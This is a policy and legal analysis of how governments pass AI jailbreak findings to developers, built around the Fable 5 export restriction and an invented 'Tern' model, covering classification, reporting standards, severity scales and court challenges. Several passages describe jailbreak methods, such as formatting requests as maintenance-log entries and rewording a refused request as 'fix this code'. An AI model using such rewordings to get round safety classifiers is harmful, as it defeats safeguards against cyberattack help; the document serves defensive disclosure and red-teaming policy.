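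Under the charter, which the government revised in 2017, agencies consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to discover the flaw, how much harm it could do and whether the maker can repair it. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence and police work, and consider whether other methods would serve as well. They also consider relations with industry and foreign partners. The default is to disclose the flaw unless an agency has a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it.

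The review requirement has exceptions for flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government under a similar understanding. Andrew Crocker of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in Dark Reading's *White House releases new charter for using, disclosing security vulnerabilities* that this could be a loophole, because such agreements are reportedly very common in the trade.

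The public can barely judge how well the process works. The government has claimed to disclose more than 90% of the flaws it reviews, but without giving totals. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that in the first few years only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and not in the way the charter required. ODNI, the office that oversees the intelligence agencies, reported 39 disclosures for fiscal 2023 in its *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Ten of those were flaws from earlier years that the board had chosen to keep secret. The law, as published on GovInfo, also requires the report to state how many of the disclosed flaws are known to have been patched, but ODNI wrote that the intelligence agencies do not collect that information. Apart from this reporting duty, the process is only policy, so a president can change it. Daniel (2026), in *After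 the Flood*, argues that it needs to change because AI is about to uncover so many flaws.

It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a software flaw under the process, but the default of disclosure would suit one well. An agency that keeps a software flaw secret can go on using it, but officials who restrict a model have already told the developer that something is wrong, so they have less to gain from withholding the details. They could also copy the process's deadlines and its requirement to consult agencies whose job is defence.

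In July 2026 the White House opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which gathers reports of software flaws from government and industry and coordinates repairs. Anthropic has promised to take part. Gold Eagle could also become a channel for reporting jailbreaks, but at launch the administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

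### Ways to tell a developer

The simplest approach is to send the developer the parts of the finding that are not secret. The classification order requires agencies to mark which portions of a document are classified and at what level, a practice called portion marking. It also requires them, where practicable, to put secret material in a separate addendum when there is only a small amount of it. If the NSA had prepared its assessment of Fable 5 this way, the Commerce Department might have been able to send most of it to Anthropic on the first evening. But a paragraph is classified at the level of its most secret clause, so if the writer describes the jailbreak and the interception in the same paragraph, the whole paragraph stays secret.

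Officials can then write an unclassified summary, but this takes more work and the summary may be too vague to use. "Foreign military users may obtain cyber capabilities from Tern" would be accurate and safe to release, but Larkfield's engineers could not act on it. Summaries also fail when the method itself is secret, because any useful description would reveal it.

The government could also brief any of the developer's employees who have security clearances and have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The order lets them see only what they need "to perform or assist in a lawful and authorized governmental function". An engineer repairing a flaw at the government's request would probably qualify.

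However, the best engineer for the job may not be able to attend. The United States grants clearances only to its own citizens, with rare and limited exceptions, and AI companies employ many foreign researchers. The June 12 order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from the models, so they could not have tested a repair on Fable 5 even if officials had given them an unclassified description of the jailbreak.

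A cleared engineer who attends the briefing may not be able to use the information either. To retrain a classifier, Larkfield has to write hundreds of example prompts, store them on its ordinary computers and let colleagues check the results. If the maintenance-log trick is classified, the engineer can't do any of this without disclosing it. Even suggesting that the team look at requests in unusual formats could lead to penalties, because the order covers negligent disclosure as well as deliberate leaks. A briefing can persuade a company's leaders that a threat is real, but its engineers can't fix the problem unless officials also release the technical part.

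In an emergency, an agency head can show classified information to people who would not normally qualify, including foreigners. There must be an imminent threat to life or a need to defend the homeland, and officials must share as little information as possible with as few people as possible. This would let the right engineer see the information, but the information would stay classified afterwards, so the engineer still couldn't put it into the training data.

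Outside lawyers with clearances could read the evidence and argue that it does not justify the restriction. The same problem is harder for them, because officials may say that a lawyer contesting the restriction is not assisting a governmental function. Even with access, a lawyer might miss a technical mistake, such as a test on a retired version of Tern, and could not ask an engineer without clearance about it.

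### Rewriting a secret paragraph

Suppose an intelligence agency sends the Commerce Department this paragraph about Tern, with every detail invented:

> (TOP SECRET) In a call we intercepted on May 3, two officers of a foreign signals unit discussed how to get Tern to produce attack code for Brightwater routers. They write the request as an entry in a maintenance log. A source in the unit tells us that six officers know the method. On May 14 our laboratory tried it on Tern 2.1 with normal safeguards, and 14 of 20 attempts succeeded.

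An official could sort the details like this:

| Detail | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The intercepted call and the source | Withhold | The unit would learn how the Americans know |
| Six officers know the method | Withhold | The unit could narrow its search for the source |
| The maintenance-log format | Tell | Engineers cannot repair the classifier without it |
| Attack code for Brightwater routers | Tell | Larkfield can check whether rival models write it too |
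| Tern 2.1, normal safeguards, 14 of 20 | Tell | The test was the government's own and does not involve the source |
| May 14 | Withhold | The unit might connect the test with the call |

The summary would then read:

> Tern 2.1, with its normal safeguards on, writes working attack code for Brightwater routers when the request looks like an entry in a maintenance log. A government laboratory succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts.

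Larkfield's engineers could try the trick within minutes of reading this. But a foreign officer with a stolen copy would learn that the Americans knew about the log format. Only six officers know the method, so that might be enough to endanger the source. The laboratory could reduce the risk by trying similar formats. If shipping lists and error reports also worked, the summary could refer to "requests formatted as machine records", which any tester might have found by chance. The broader description would also lead Larkfield to repair more of the flaw. The extra tests might take several days, during which Tern would stay under restriction. If only the log format worked, officials would have to choose between protecting the source and helping with the repair.

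Officials would also want Larkfield to leave the unit's accounts open for now. They couldn't put that request in the summary, because it would show that an agency was interested in particular users. If Larkfield's head of security had a clearance, officials could tell that person instead. The head of security would then have to stop colleagues from closing the accounts without being able to tell them why.

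## What a technical finding must contain for the developer to check and repair it

The two-sentence summary about Tern would let Larkfield's engineers start work, because it gives the version, the safeguards, the method and the success rate. To settle an argument about how serious the flaw is, Larkfield would also need to see what Tern wrote and know whether other models write the same thing.

Developers already expect this kind of detail from volunteers. Anthropic asks anyone who reports a jailbreak to describe it fully enough for the company to reproduce it. On HackerOne, a website for reporting software flaws, it requires researchers to check each flaw first and supply a working demonstration.

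### Six things to report

| What to report | In Tern's case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version and safeguard settings | Tern 2.1, normal safeguards on | Engineers may test a different product from the one that failed |
| Method | Requests formatted as a maintenance log | Engineers cannot reproduce the flaw, or they repair a different one |
| Full outputs | All 20 answers, including the 6 failures | Nobody can check what the laboratory counted as a success |
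| Attempts and successes | 14 successes in 20 attempts | A fluke looks like a reliable method |
| Harm shown | The code took control of a real Brightwater router | Broken code looks as dangerous as working code |
| Comparison with other models | The same request, sent to three rival models | Officials may restrict Tern while its rivals offer the same help |

A finding must state the safeguard settings because testers often work under conditions that no attacker has. In 2025 OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute versions of its models with some safeguards removed, let it read the reasoning of the systems that monitor conversations, and turned off account bans. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) explains that this helped the institute find failures that malicious users would have much more trouble finding. An attacker who needs hundreds of suspicious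 requests to develop a jailbreak might lose the account before succeeding, so a finding that didn't mention the disabled bans would overstate the danger.

Full outputs matter because a model can agree to a harmful request and then write nonsense. Automated graders sometimes count such an answer as a success because the model didn't refuse. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, guards against this by counting a success only if at least four of five AI judges agree. The study attacked three Anthropic models, including Fable 5, with requests covering 7,826 harmful aims, and used the same judges for every model.

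### What Amazon's researchers did

Katie Moussouris, the security expert to whom Anthropic showed the paper, gives the fullest public description of Amazon's tests. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers took open-source programs with publicly known flaws and added code with flaws they had planted. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, another Anthropic model, to look for security problems in the code. Fable 5 declined, but it complied when the researchers changed the request to "fix this code". Turning the results into scripts for testing the repairs took several manual steps.

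She describes the method, the code and the models, but mentions only Anthropic's models. Neither she nor Anthropic has said how many times the researchers tried each request.

The two also describe the most worrying output differently. Moussouris writes about scripts that test repairs, while Anthropic writes that in one case Fable 5 produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. These may be the same thing, since engineers often test a repair by attacking the program before and after applying it. But it matters how much the model helped, and only the full outputs would show whether it wrote the whole attack or the researchers had to assemble it themselves.

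Moussouris thinks the model did what a defender needs and that it is a mistake to call this a bypass. However, *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses. Fable 5 had refused one request and granted another that needed much the same skill, so an official could reasonably worry that rewording would also work on more dangerous requests.

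Anthropic's rules do not fully support either view. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a list that classes fixing simple or already identified flaws as benign and developing exploits as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block. Most of what Amazon's researchers obtained seems to fall in the benign category, but the single exploit looks closer to the high-risk one, even though Anthropic described the whole episode as routine defensive work.

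### Who else has assessed the finding

Moussouris said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. But her review did little to persuade the administration. Kahn recounts an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that her involvement may have made matters worse. An expert both sides had agreed on would have been more useful, even with the same qualifications and opinion.

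About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restriction. They argued that Mythos-class models are very good, but not uniquely so, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi could review code in a similar way. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read Amazon's paper, so the letter is evidence about what other models can do but provides little evidence about what Amazon found.

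The government has published no technical assessment of its own. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, quotes the administration as saying that the jailbreak came from a "highly credible trusted partner". That describes who reported the jailbreak but not what the model did. When the restriction ended, Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (CyberScoop, *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*), but he gave no results. Amazon's paper is also unpublished, so most of the technical record comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that the flaw was minor.

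### Anthropic's retests on other models

Anthropic ran the comparison that Amazon's paper apparently lacked. It found that many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. It then tried the one exploit on those three and on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and all eight could produce it. Anthropic had already said in its June 12 statement that other public models found the flaws without any bypass. The comparison is therefore fair, because a user would not have needed to jailbreak another model to get the same help.

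CyberScoop likewise describes the abilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. But Anthropic did not publish the prompts, outputs or number of attempts from its retests, so an outsider cannot check them any more easily than Amazon's results.

The tests were also easy. Some of the flaws were already public, and models may have read about them in training. A test that eight models all pass cannot show which is strongest. The retests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence that the bypass could never give an attacker anything new. Officials worried that it could, because they believed it opened up the more powerful abilities of Mythos.

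Testers could have answered that question with a harder test. Anthropic says it wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models miss. Testers could collect programs in which Mythos 5 finds flaws that weaker models miss, then use the reported method to ask Fable 5 to examine those programs. If Fable 5 found the flaws, the officials were right to worry. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but did not describe a test like this one.

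### The new classifier and what it cost

Anthropic then worked with the government to train a new classifier, and reported that it blocks the technique in Amazon's paper in over 99% of cases. Anthropic wrote that in a very small share of cases the model may still give information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could also find the flaws in Amazon's sample. The user therefore loses whatever extra ability Fable 5 has, and a weaker model handles the ordinary task.

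Press accounts have reported a stronger result than Anthropic did. CyberScoop gives the rate as 99.9%, which would mean that at most 1 attempt in 1,000 gets through, instead of 1 in 100. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* states that CAISI independently verified the figure of over 99%. Anthropic reported only that CAISI considered the old and new safeguards extremely strong in general, without saying that CAISI had confirmed the rate.

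The figure also covers only the reported technique. A classifier might block nearly every copy of one request and still miss a different one, so a developer needs a separate measure of how well the classifier blocks jailbreaks in general. Anthropic reported that an earlier generation of classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%. The company has not given a comparable figure for the Fable 5 repair.

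Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. The block rate suggests she was wrong about the first part, at least for the exact technique. She was right that a fix would have a downside, since the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests, but Anthropic has not said how many more. Officials who set a target for blocking should also ask for this number, because a developer could reach 100% by refusing every request to fix code.

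### How much a number of attempts can show

Suppose Tern has a fixed chance of writing the router code each time someone sends the maintenance-log request. The laboratory's 14 successes in 20 attempts give an estimate of 70%, but luck affects the result of any short run. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from 46% to 88%. The uncertainty hardly matters for this finding, because an attacker can try again and a rate at either end of the range would be alarming.

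The number of attempts matters much more when the report contains a single success. At 95% confidence, one success in one attempt is consistent with any true rate from 2.5% to 100%, while one success in 100 attempts is consistent with a rate between about 0.03% and 5.4%. A developer told only that the model "produced an exploit" cannot tell these cases apart, and would not know how many times to repeat the request before concluding that the report was wrong.

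A run with no successes can also mislead. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose Larkfield repairs Tern, but the trick still works 10% of the time. If the laboratory repeats its 20 attempts, the chance that it sees no successes and passes the model is 0.9^20, or about 12%.

The government's condition was that fewer than 1 attempt in 100 should succeed. To be 95% confident of that, the laboratory needs 299 attempts with no success, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is below 0.05. As a rule of thumb, after *n* attempts with no success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If one attempt succeeds, the laboratory needs 473 in total to support the same conclusion. Officials should therefore specify the number of attempts as well as the target rate.

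These calculations assume that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences withstood 198,000 attempts, over more than 1,700 hours, without a universal jailbreak. By the rule of thumb, the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 1 in 66,000. But a new kind of attack can have a very different success rate. The next month, the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated method for finding jailbreaks in models whose inner workings the attacker cannot see. CNAS reports that before Fable 5's release, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with the model within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

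### Scoring how serious a jailbreak is

Anthropic's draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, rates a finding at one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on capability gain (how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools), breadth, ease of weaponization and discoverability, then adds the four scores to get a provisional level. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the finding CJS-0. Assessors may raise the provisional level if they think it understates the danger, but may not lower it.

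Here are two invented findings about Tern.

| | Minor finding | Grave finding |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | A request worded as homework gets Tern to explain a textbook flaw in a sample program | A short prompt gets Tern to plan and write working attacks on many kinds of system |
| Capability gain | 0: every rival model explains it without a jailbreak | Highest score: speeds up even experts, and no other available model can do it |
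| Breadth | Not scored | Highest score: works on nearly every target tried |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Highest score: works on the first try |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Highest score: someone has posted the prompt publicly |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Both results agree with Anthropic's own examples. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that the company rated an attack copied from common tutorials as CJS-0 and a public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks as CJS-4.

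The maintenance-log trick is harder to score. If rival models write the same router code on request, the trick scores CJS-0, however reliably it works. If they don't, it could score much higher. Larkfield could check the rivals itself, but it would struggle to score discoverability, because the number of people who know the trick is one of the details officials wanted to keep secret. The officials could give Larkfield a score for discoverability without explaining it.

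If Anthropic's retests are right, Amazon's finding would probably be CJS-0 too, even though the technique takes only three words. A government that disagreed could cite the provision for raising the level, which lists as one reason that the jailbreak exploits a fundamental ability that will take a long time to patch. Moussouris believed something close to that about this jailbreak.

A level can also go out of date. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today every scanner detects it, so the same output would be CJS-0. A finding therefore needs a date and a list of the models used for comparison, or the developer and the government may score the same jailbreak against different baselines.

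CNAS proposes different criteria: how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the unlocked content is, how many people could obtain it, and its "depth". Depth describes whether the jailbreak works only for a single exchange, through a longer conversation, or while the model works alone on a long task. Anthropic's scale doesn't score this separately, although a jailbreak that keeps working through a long task could do far more damage.

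Resilient Cyber points out another gap, based on two decades of experience with severity scores for ordinary software. The draft gives a jailbreak the same score whether it occurs in a customer-service chatbot, where it is a small problem, or in a system that controls a company's servers, where it is a large one. Resilient Cyber also argues that companies should not own the system that grades their models. It would prefer an independent body such as OWASP, a nonprofit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. In late November 2026 Anthropic still described its scale as an early draft, and it does not seem to have published a revised version.

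### How government testers usually pass on findings

Government testers were already sending findings to developers before the June order, usually through direct contact between technical staff. In 2024 NIST announced that CAISI's predecessor would give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. The best-documented cases are from 2025.

In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and computers on a person's behalf. CAISI found two security flaws but at first thought other protections made them useless to an attacker. After more work, it combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. In certain circumstances, the attack could have let a skilled attacker control the computers the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the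 company fixed the flaws within one business day. If CAISI had sent only its first impression, OpenAI might have treated the flaws as far less urgent.

The UK AI Security Institute's work with OpenAI was slower and more continuous. From May to August 2025, the institute looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent more than a dozen detailed reports, and the two teams met about once a week. OpenAI repaired some flaws by changing its software and others by correcting how it enforced its rules or retraining classifiers. The institute tested again after each round. OpenAI does not give a repair time for each flaw, but reports that the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

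As with Fable 5, most of the detail comes from the developer. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that the work led to security improvements at both companies, but refers readers to the companies' posts for specifics. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, and adds that the work depended on access to non-public tools and details of the safeguards. Burges Salmon, a British law firm that summarised the companies' accounts, also says that this access and the sustained contact made repairs faster.

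Repair times differ partly because the flaws differ. Engineers can often correct an ordinary software error in a day, but a classifier needs new training examples and then tests for false alarms. Anthropic had up to eighteen days to repair Fable 5's safeguards while the model was switched off. OpenAI's products generally stayed available while the company addressed the institute's reports.

Outside researchers have a less reliable way to report flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their reporting programmes. Anthropic now has an unpaid programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. The programme requires no confidentiality agreement and lets researchers warn other affected companies. Anthropic has also promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response. Its published commitments include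 no matching promise from the government to notify Anthropic.

CNAS suggests that CAISI and the NSA set up a permanent process to receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, try variations, and test them on other companies' models before officials decide how to respond. Their results would give a developer most of what it needs. If the original tip is secret, the testers could leave it out and send the developer a record of their own attempts. They might finish within a day for a technique as simple as the one in Amazon's paper. A more complicated jailbreak could take weeks to reproduce, and officials might have to restrict the model before they knew how reliably the method worked.

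## Contesting a restriction without seeing the reasons

A developer that doubts a finding, or doesn't know what it is, can ask for reasons, apply for a licence, appeal inside the Commerce Department, sue, turn to Congress or negotiate. The table gives estimates of when each option would have produced an answer if Anthropic had started on Monday, June 15, the first working day after the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The court dates are estimated from the pace of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Defense Department.

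| Option | Likely date of an answer | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for reasons | No deadline | Whatever officials choose to say |
| Request records under the Freedom of Information Act | Mid-July at the earliest | Records that no exemption covers |
| Apply for a licence | By mid-September | Reasons for a denial, and any changes that would help |
| Appeal inside the department | "Within a reasonable time" | A written statement of reasons |
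| Sue and ask for emergency relief | July 2 to July 15 | Whatever the government files to defend the order |
| Sue for a final judgment | December 3 to January 1 | Possibly the documents behind the order |
| Turn to Congress | July, when Kessler testified | Partial answers in public |
| Negotiate | June 15 | Some of the finding and evidence, in private |

The department lifted the restriction on June 30. Of the options with a predictable date, only negotiation could have produced an answer before then.

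### Asking, applying and appealing

The export rules don't require officials to answer a request for reasons, but a written request is still worth sending. Larkfield could ask which version of Tern the government tested, whether its safeguards were on, and which parts of the finding are classified. An official may be free to answer one of these questions even if the others involve secrets. If nobody answers, Larkfield can later show a judge that it asked simple questions and got no reply.

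If a developer applies for a licence and the bureau denies it, the developer has a right to written reasons. But by applying, the developer may seem to concede that letting foreigners use its model is an export. Larkfield should state in its application that it disputes this.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* sets out the rules for an internal appeal. Anyone "directly and adversely affected" by one of the bureau's administrative actions has 45 days from the date on the written notice to ask the under secretary to reconsider it. For the June 12 letter, the deadline would have been July 27. A customer that lost access might also qualify, although it would not have received the notice that started the 45 days.

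A developer can probably appeal an is-informed letter. The appeal rules exclude several actions, including new regulations, civil penalties and refusals to remove a company from the department's export blacklist, but is-informed letters are not on the list. The government could argue that such a letter works like a regulation and is therefore excluded, although section 744.22 treats a notice to one company as an alternative to publishing a rule.

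Winning the appeal would be difficult. The under secretary is Jeffrey Kessler, who joined some of the June 12 calls and later defended the order to Congress. He can delegate the decision only to another official in the bureau, and all of them work for Lutnick, who signed the letter. When it files the appeal, the developer must explain precisely why the action was wrong, and the under secretary ordinarily accepts nothing more after 30 days. He can refuse a hearing and can consider information that the developer has not seen. The restriction stays in force during the appeal unless he agrees to suspend it.

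The under secretary must decide an appeal in writing and state his reasons, and the rule has no exception for secret reasons, though he might satisfy it by repeating that there is a risk of diversion to military intelligence. An appeal is still cheap compared with a lawsuit, and a judge might ask why the developer had not tried one first.

### What the export statute leaves for a court

Most companies that challenge a federal agency rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions and how courts review them. Under the Act, a judge can set aside a decision that is "arbitrary and capricious", meaning unreasonable on the evidence. The judge must review the whole record, so the agency normally has to hand over the documents behind its decision.

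A developer that challenges an export order can use neither provision. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code (*Administrative procedure*, 2024) exempts the department's export control functions from the Act's requirements for public consultation, hearings and judicial review. The Freedom of Information Act still applies, but an agency has 20 working days to answer a request and often takes longer. Congress has treated export controls this way for decades. The National Academies noted that the 1979 export law was the only major export control statute with such an exemption from judicial review.

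In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic against the Defense Department on several grounds. A developer could use only some of those grounds to challenge an export order.

| Claim | Result in California | Against an export order |
|---|---|---|
| Officials punished the company for its speech | Won | Available |
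| Officials denied it due process | Won | Available |
| The decision was arbitrary and capricious | Won | Excluded |
| Officials broke the statute's own rules | Won under the Administrative Procedure Act | Excluded in that form |
| Officials exceeded their powers, argued outside the Act | Lost | Available, but hard to win |

Constitutional claims survive because courts do not lightly assume that Congress meant to block them. In *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), the D.C. Circuit required "clear and convincing" evidence that Congress intended to do so. The foreign investment law barred review of the President's decisions outright, but as Lawfare explained, neither its text nor its legislative history addressed constitutional claims, so the court heard Ralls's case. Section 4821 restricts review less, since it makes parts of one statute inapplicable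 and does not mention the Constitution.

A court that agrees to hear a constitutional claim can still reject it. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due process claim in September because the Defense Department had promptly told the company its reasons and then let it contest them. The Commerce Department could also point to the June talks and its internal appeal, although its letter explained much less.

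A developer can also argue that the department exceeded its legal powers. Judges have long heard such claims even where the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply. In Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025), the Supreme Court limited them to cases in which an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute. A judge might therefore conclude that the department misread the word "export" but still reject the claim because the misreading was an ordinary mistake.

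This argument needs no secret evidence, so a developer that knows nothing about the finding can still make it. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued on June 23, used it. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company also claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5. Harvard Law Review gives one reason a court might agree that the department exceeded its powers. The bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology does not in itself amount to a release of it.

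The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. If a rival can copy a model's abilities this way, giving it access begins to resemble transferring the technology itself. A judge could weigh both arguments without learning what Fable 5 had done.

A developer can also learn the government's reasons by suing, because the government has to say something in its defence. The Defense Department dated its written determination against Anthropic March 3, but the company did not receive it until March 19, ten days after it sued. In an export case, the developer could not use the Administrative Procedure Act to demand the whole record, so it would have to persuade the judge that its constitutional claim required particular documents.

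### How judges handle secret evidence

The bureau's appeal rules let the government submit classified information to a court ex parte and in camera, meaning that the judge reads it in private and the developer's lawyers do not see it. If Larkfield sued, the government could use this provision for the intercepted call about Tern, but not for an unclassified laboratory record, because the provision covers only classified information. To withhold the record, the government might claim executive privilege, which protects some internal advice and deliberations. The government raised that privilege in the Ralls case, but the appeals court declined to rule on it, according to JD Supra's *Ralls Case*.

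A judge can rely on evidence read ex parte, but evidence covered by the state secrets privilege leaves the case and neither side can use it. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in United States v. Reynolds in 1953, in a suit brought by the widows of three civilians killed when a military plane carrying secret equipment crashed. The head of the department must personally consider the material and formally claim the privilege. The judge must accept the claim if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets. The judges in Reynolds never read the Air Force's accident report. When a victim's daughter obtained it decades later, it described problems with the plane's maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment.

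The government can choose whichever method helps its case. It could show a judge the intercepted call ex parte, because the call supports the restriction. But if a secret government test had found that every rival model wrote the same router code as Tern, officials could claim the privilege and withhold the test from Larkfield. Larkfield would then lose if it could not prove its case any other way.

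A lawyer with a security clearance could read the evidence and answer it. In the Guantánamo detention cases, cleared lawyers read secret evidence in a secure office near Washington but could not discuss it with their clients. In most civil suits a judge has little power to require such access, because the executive branch decides who gets a clearance and who needs to see a document. In 1980 Congress gave criminal courts a procedure for replacing secret evidence with unclassified summaries, but it has passed no general equivalent for civil suits. American courts also have no standing group of special advocates like the one Britain uses in closed hearings.

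Judges often try to avoid the problem by deciding on the public evidence alone, as they did in the TikTok case. In 2024 Congress passed a law that would in effect ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. When TikTok sued, the government gave the D.C. Circuit classified evidence that the company's lawyers could not see. The court upheld the law that December on the public record. The Supreme Court did the same in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), seven days after hearing the case.

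The majority in the TikTok case wrote only that its decision rested on the public record, "without reference to the classified evidence". Justice Neil Gorsuch went further in a separate opinion, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case* (2025). He was pleased that the Court had declined to consider the secret evidence, and wrote that efforts to use such evidence in court "present obvious constitutional concerns". He noted that the government must usually disclose its evidence so that the person affected can show that it is untrue.

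Gorsuch wrote only for himself, and the Court did not decide whether the government may use secret evidence in a case like TikTok's. The government won without the secret evidence because Congress had debated the law and officials had publicly described the danger. A judge reviewing an is-informed letter would have no such public record. The government would have to either produce an unclassified explanation, which is what the developer already wanted, or ask the judge to rely on the secret one.

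### Why short restrictions escape review

Federal courts decide only live disputes. When a restriction ends, a judge will usually dismiss a challenge to it as moot, meaning that a ruling would no longer change anything for the parties. A lawsuit takes months, so a government that lifts its restrictions within weeks will rarely have to defend them in court.

Courts make an exception for actions that are too short to litigate and likely to happen again, and this allowed Ralls to continue its challenge. The investment committee's original order against the wind farms lasted only 57 days before the President replaced it. Mondaq's *US Appellate Court Clarifies Due Process Rights* explains that the D.C. Circuit generally considers less than two years too short for a case to go all the way to the Supreme Court. The judges also thought that Ralls could face a similar order again.

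The Fable 5 restriction lasted 18 days, which would easily count as short. Anthropic could also show that it might happen again, because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement. FBI v. Fikre, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, would also help Anthropic. The government had taken Yonas Fikre off its no-fly list and declared that it would not put him back based on the information it then had. The Court unanimously let his lawsuit continue because that declaration did not rule out listing him again for the same conduct.

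But Ralls never agreed to the end of the committee's order, which the President replaced with a harsher one. Anthropic accepted commitments in return for the use of its models, so a judge could well decide that the two sides had resolved their dispute. A company that has just promised to cooperate with a department also has little reason to sue it.

Legion had made no such promise, but its case ended too. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company asked a judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. The government ordinarily has 60 days to answer a complaint, but it lifted the restriction after seven days, and Legion dropped the suit. Legion could have tried to use the exception for short restrictions, but it would have had to keep paying lawyers after regaining access and show that it was likely to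 lose access again. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", but no judge ruled on that question.

The government has argued mootness in other export cases. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (W.D. Tex. 2023), a dispute over files for 3-D printed guns, it argued that the constitutional and administrative claims were moot because the State Department no longer regulated the files.

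An internal appeal can end the same way. PRIA's *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal* describes an appeal of February 11, 2026 against a temporary ban on exporting. Such an appeal follows different rules from an appeal against an is-informed letter. The ban lapsed, and the under secretary dismissed the appeal as moot 104 days after the filing. The appellants had asked for documents and a public correction, and got neither.

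### Congress, negotiation and the pressure to settle

Members of Congress can ask questions that a developer cannot, and they control the department's money. When Kessler testified in July, his bureau was asking to increase its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, as S&P Global reported. He still would not discuss Amazon's reported warning. Members can also receive classified briefings, but they may not share the secrets with the developer. A committee could therefore confirm that the evidence exists but be unable to help the developer repair the model.

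Negotiation gave Anthropic the most information in the shortest time. In negotiations, officials can discuss a finding without setting a precedent or creating a document that a court might later read. Both sides also had reasons to hurry. Rozenshtein pointed out in the first days of the dispute that a long ban on a leading model could shake confidence in the American AI industry.

Suing and waiting for a final judgment would have been much slower. Anthropic's cases against the Defense Department took 171 days to reach one in California and 200 days in Washington. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, despite Anthropic's evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The California court granted a preliminary injunction 17 days after Anthropic sued, which is about as long as the Fable 5 restriction lasted, so courts are not always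 too slow. But Anthropic would have had a weaker case against the June 12 letter than it had in California, where it could use the Administrative Procedure Act and point to hostile public statements about its views by the President and the Defense Secretary.

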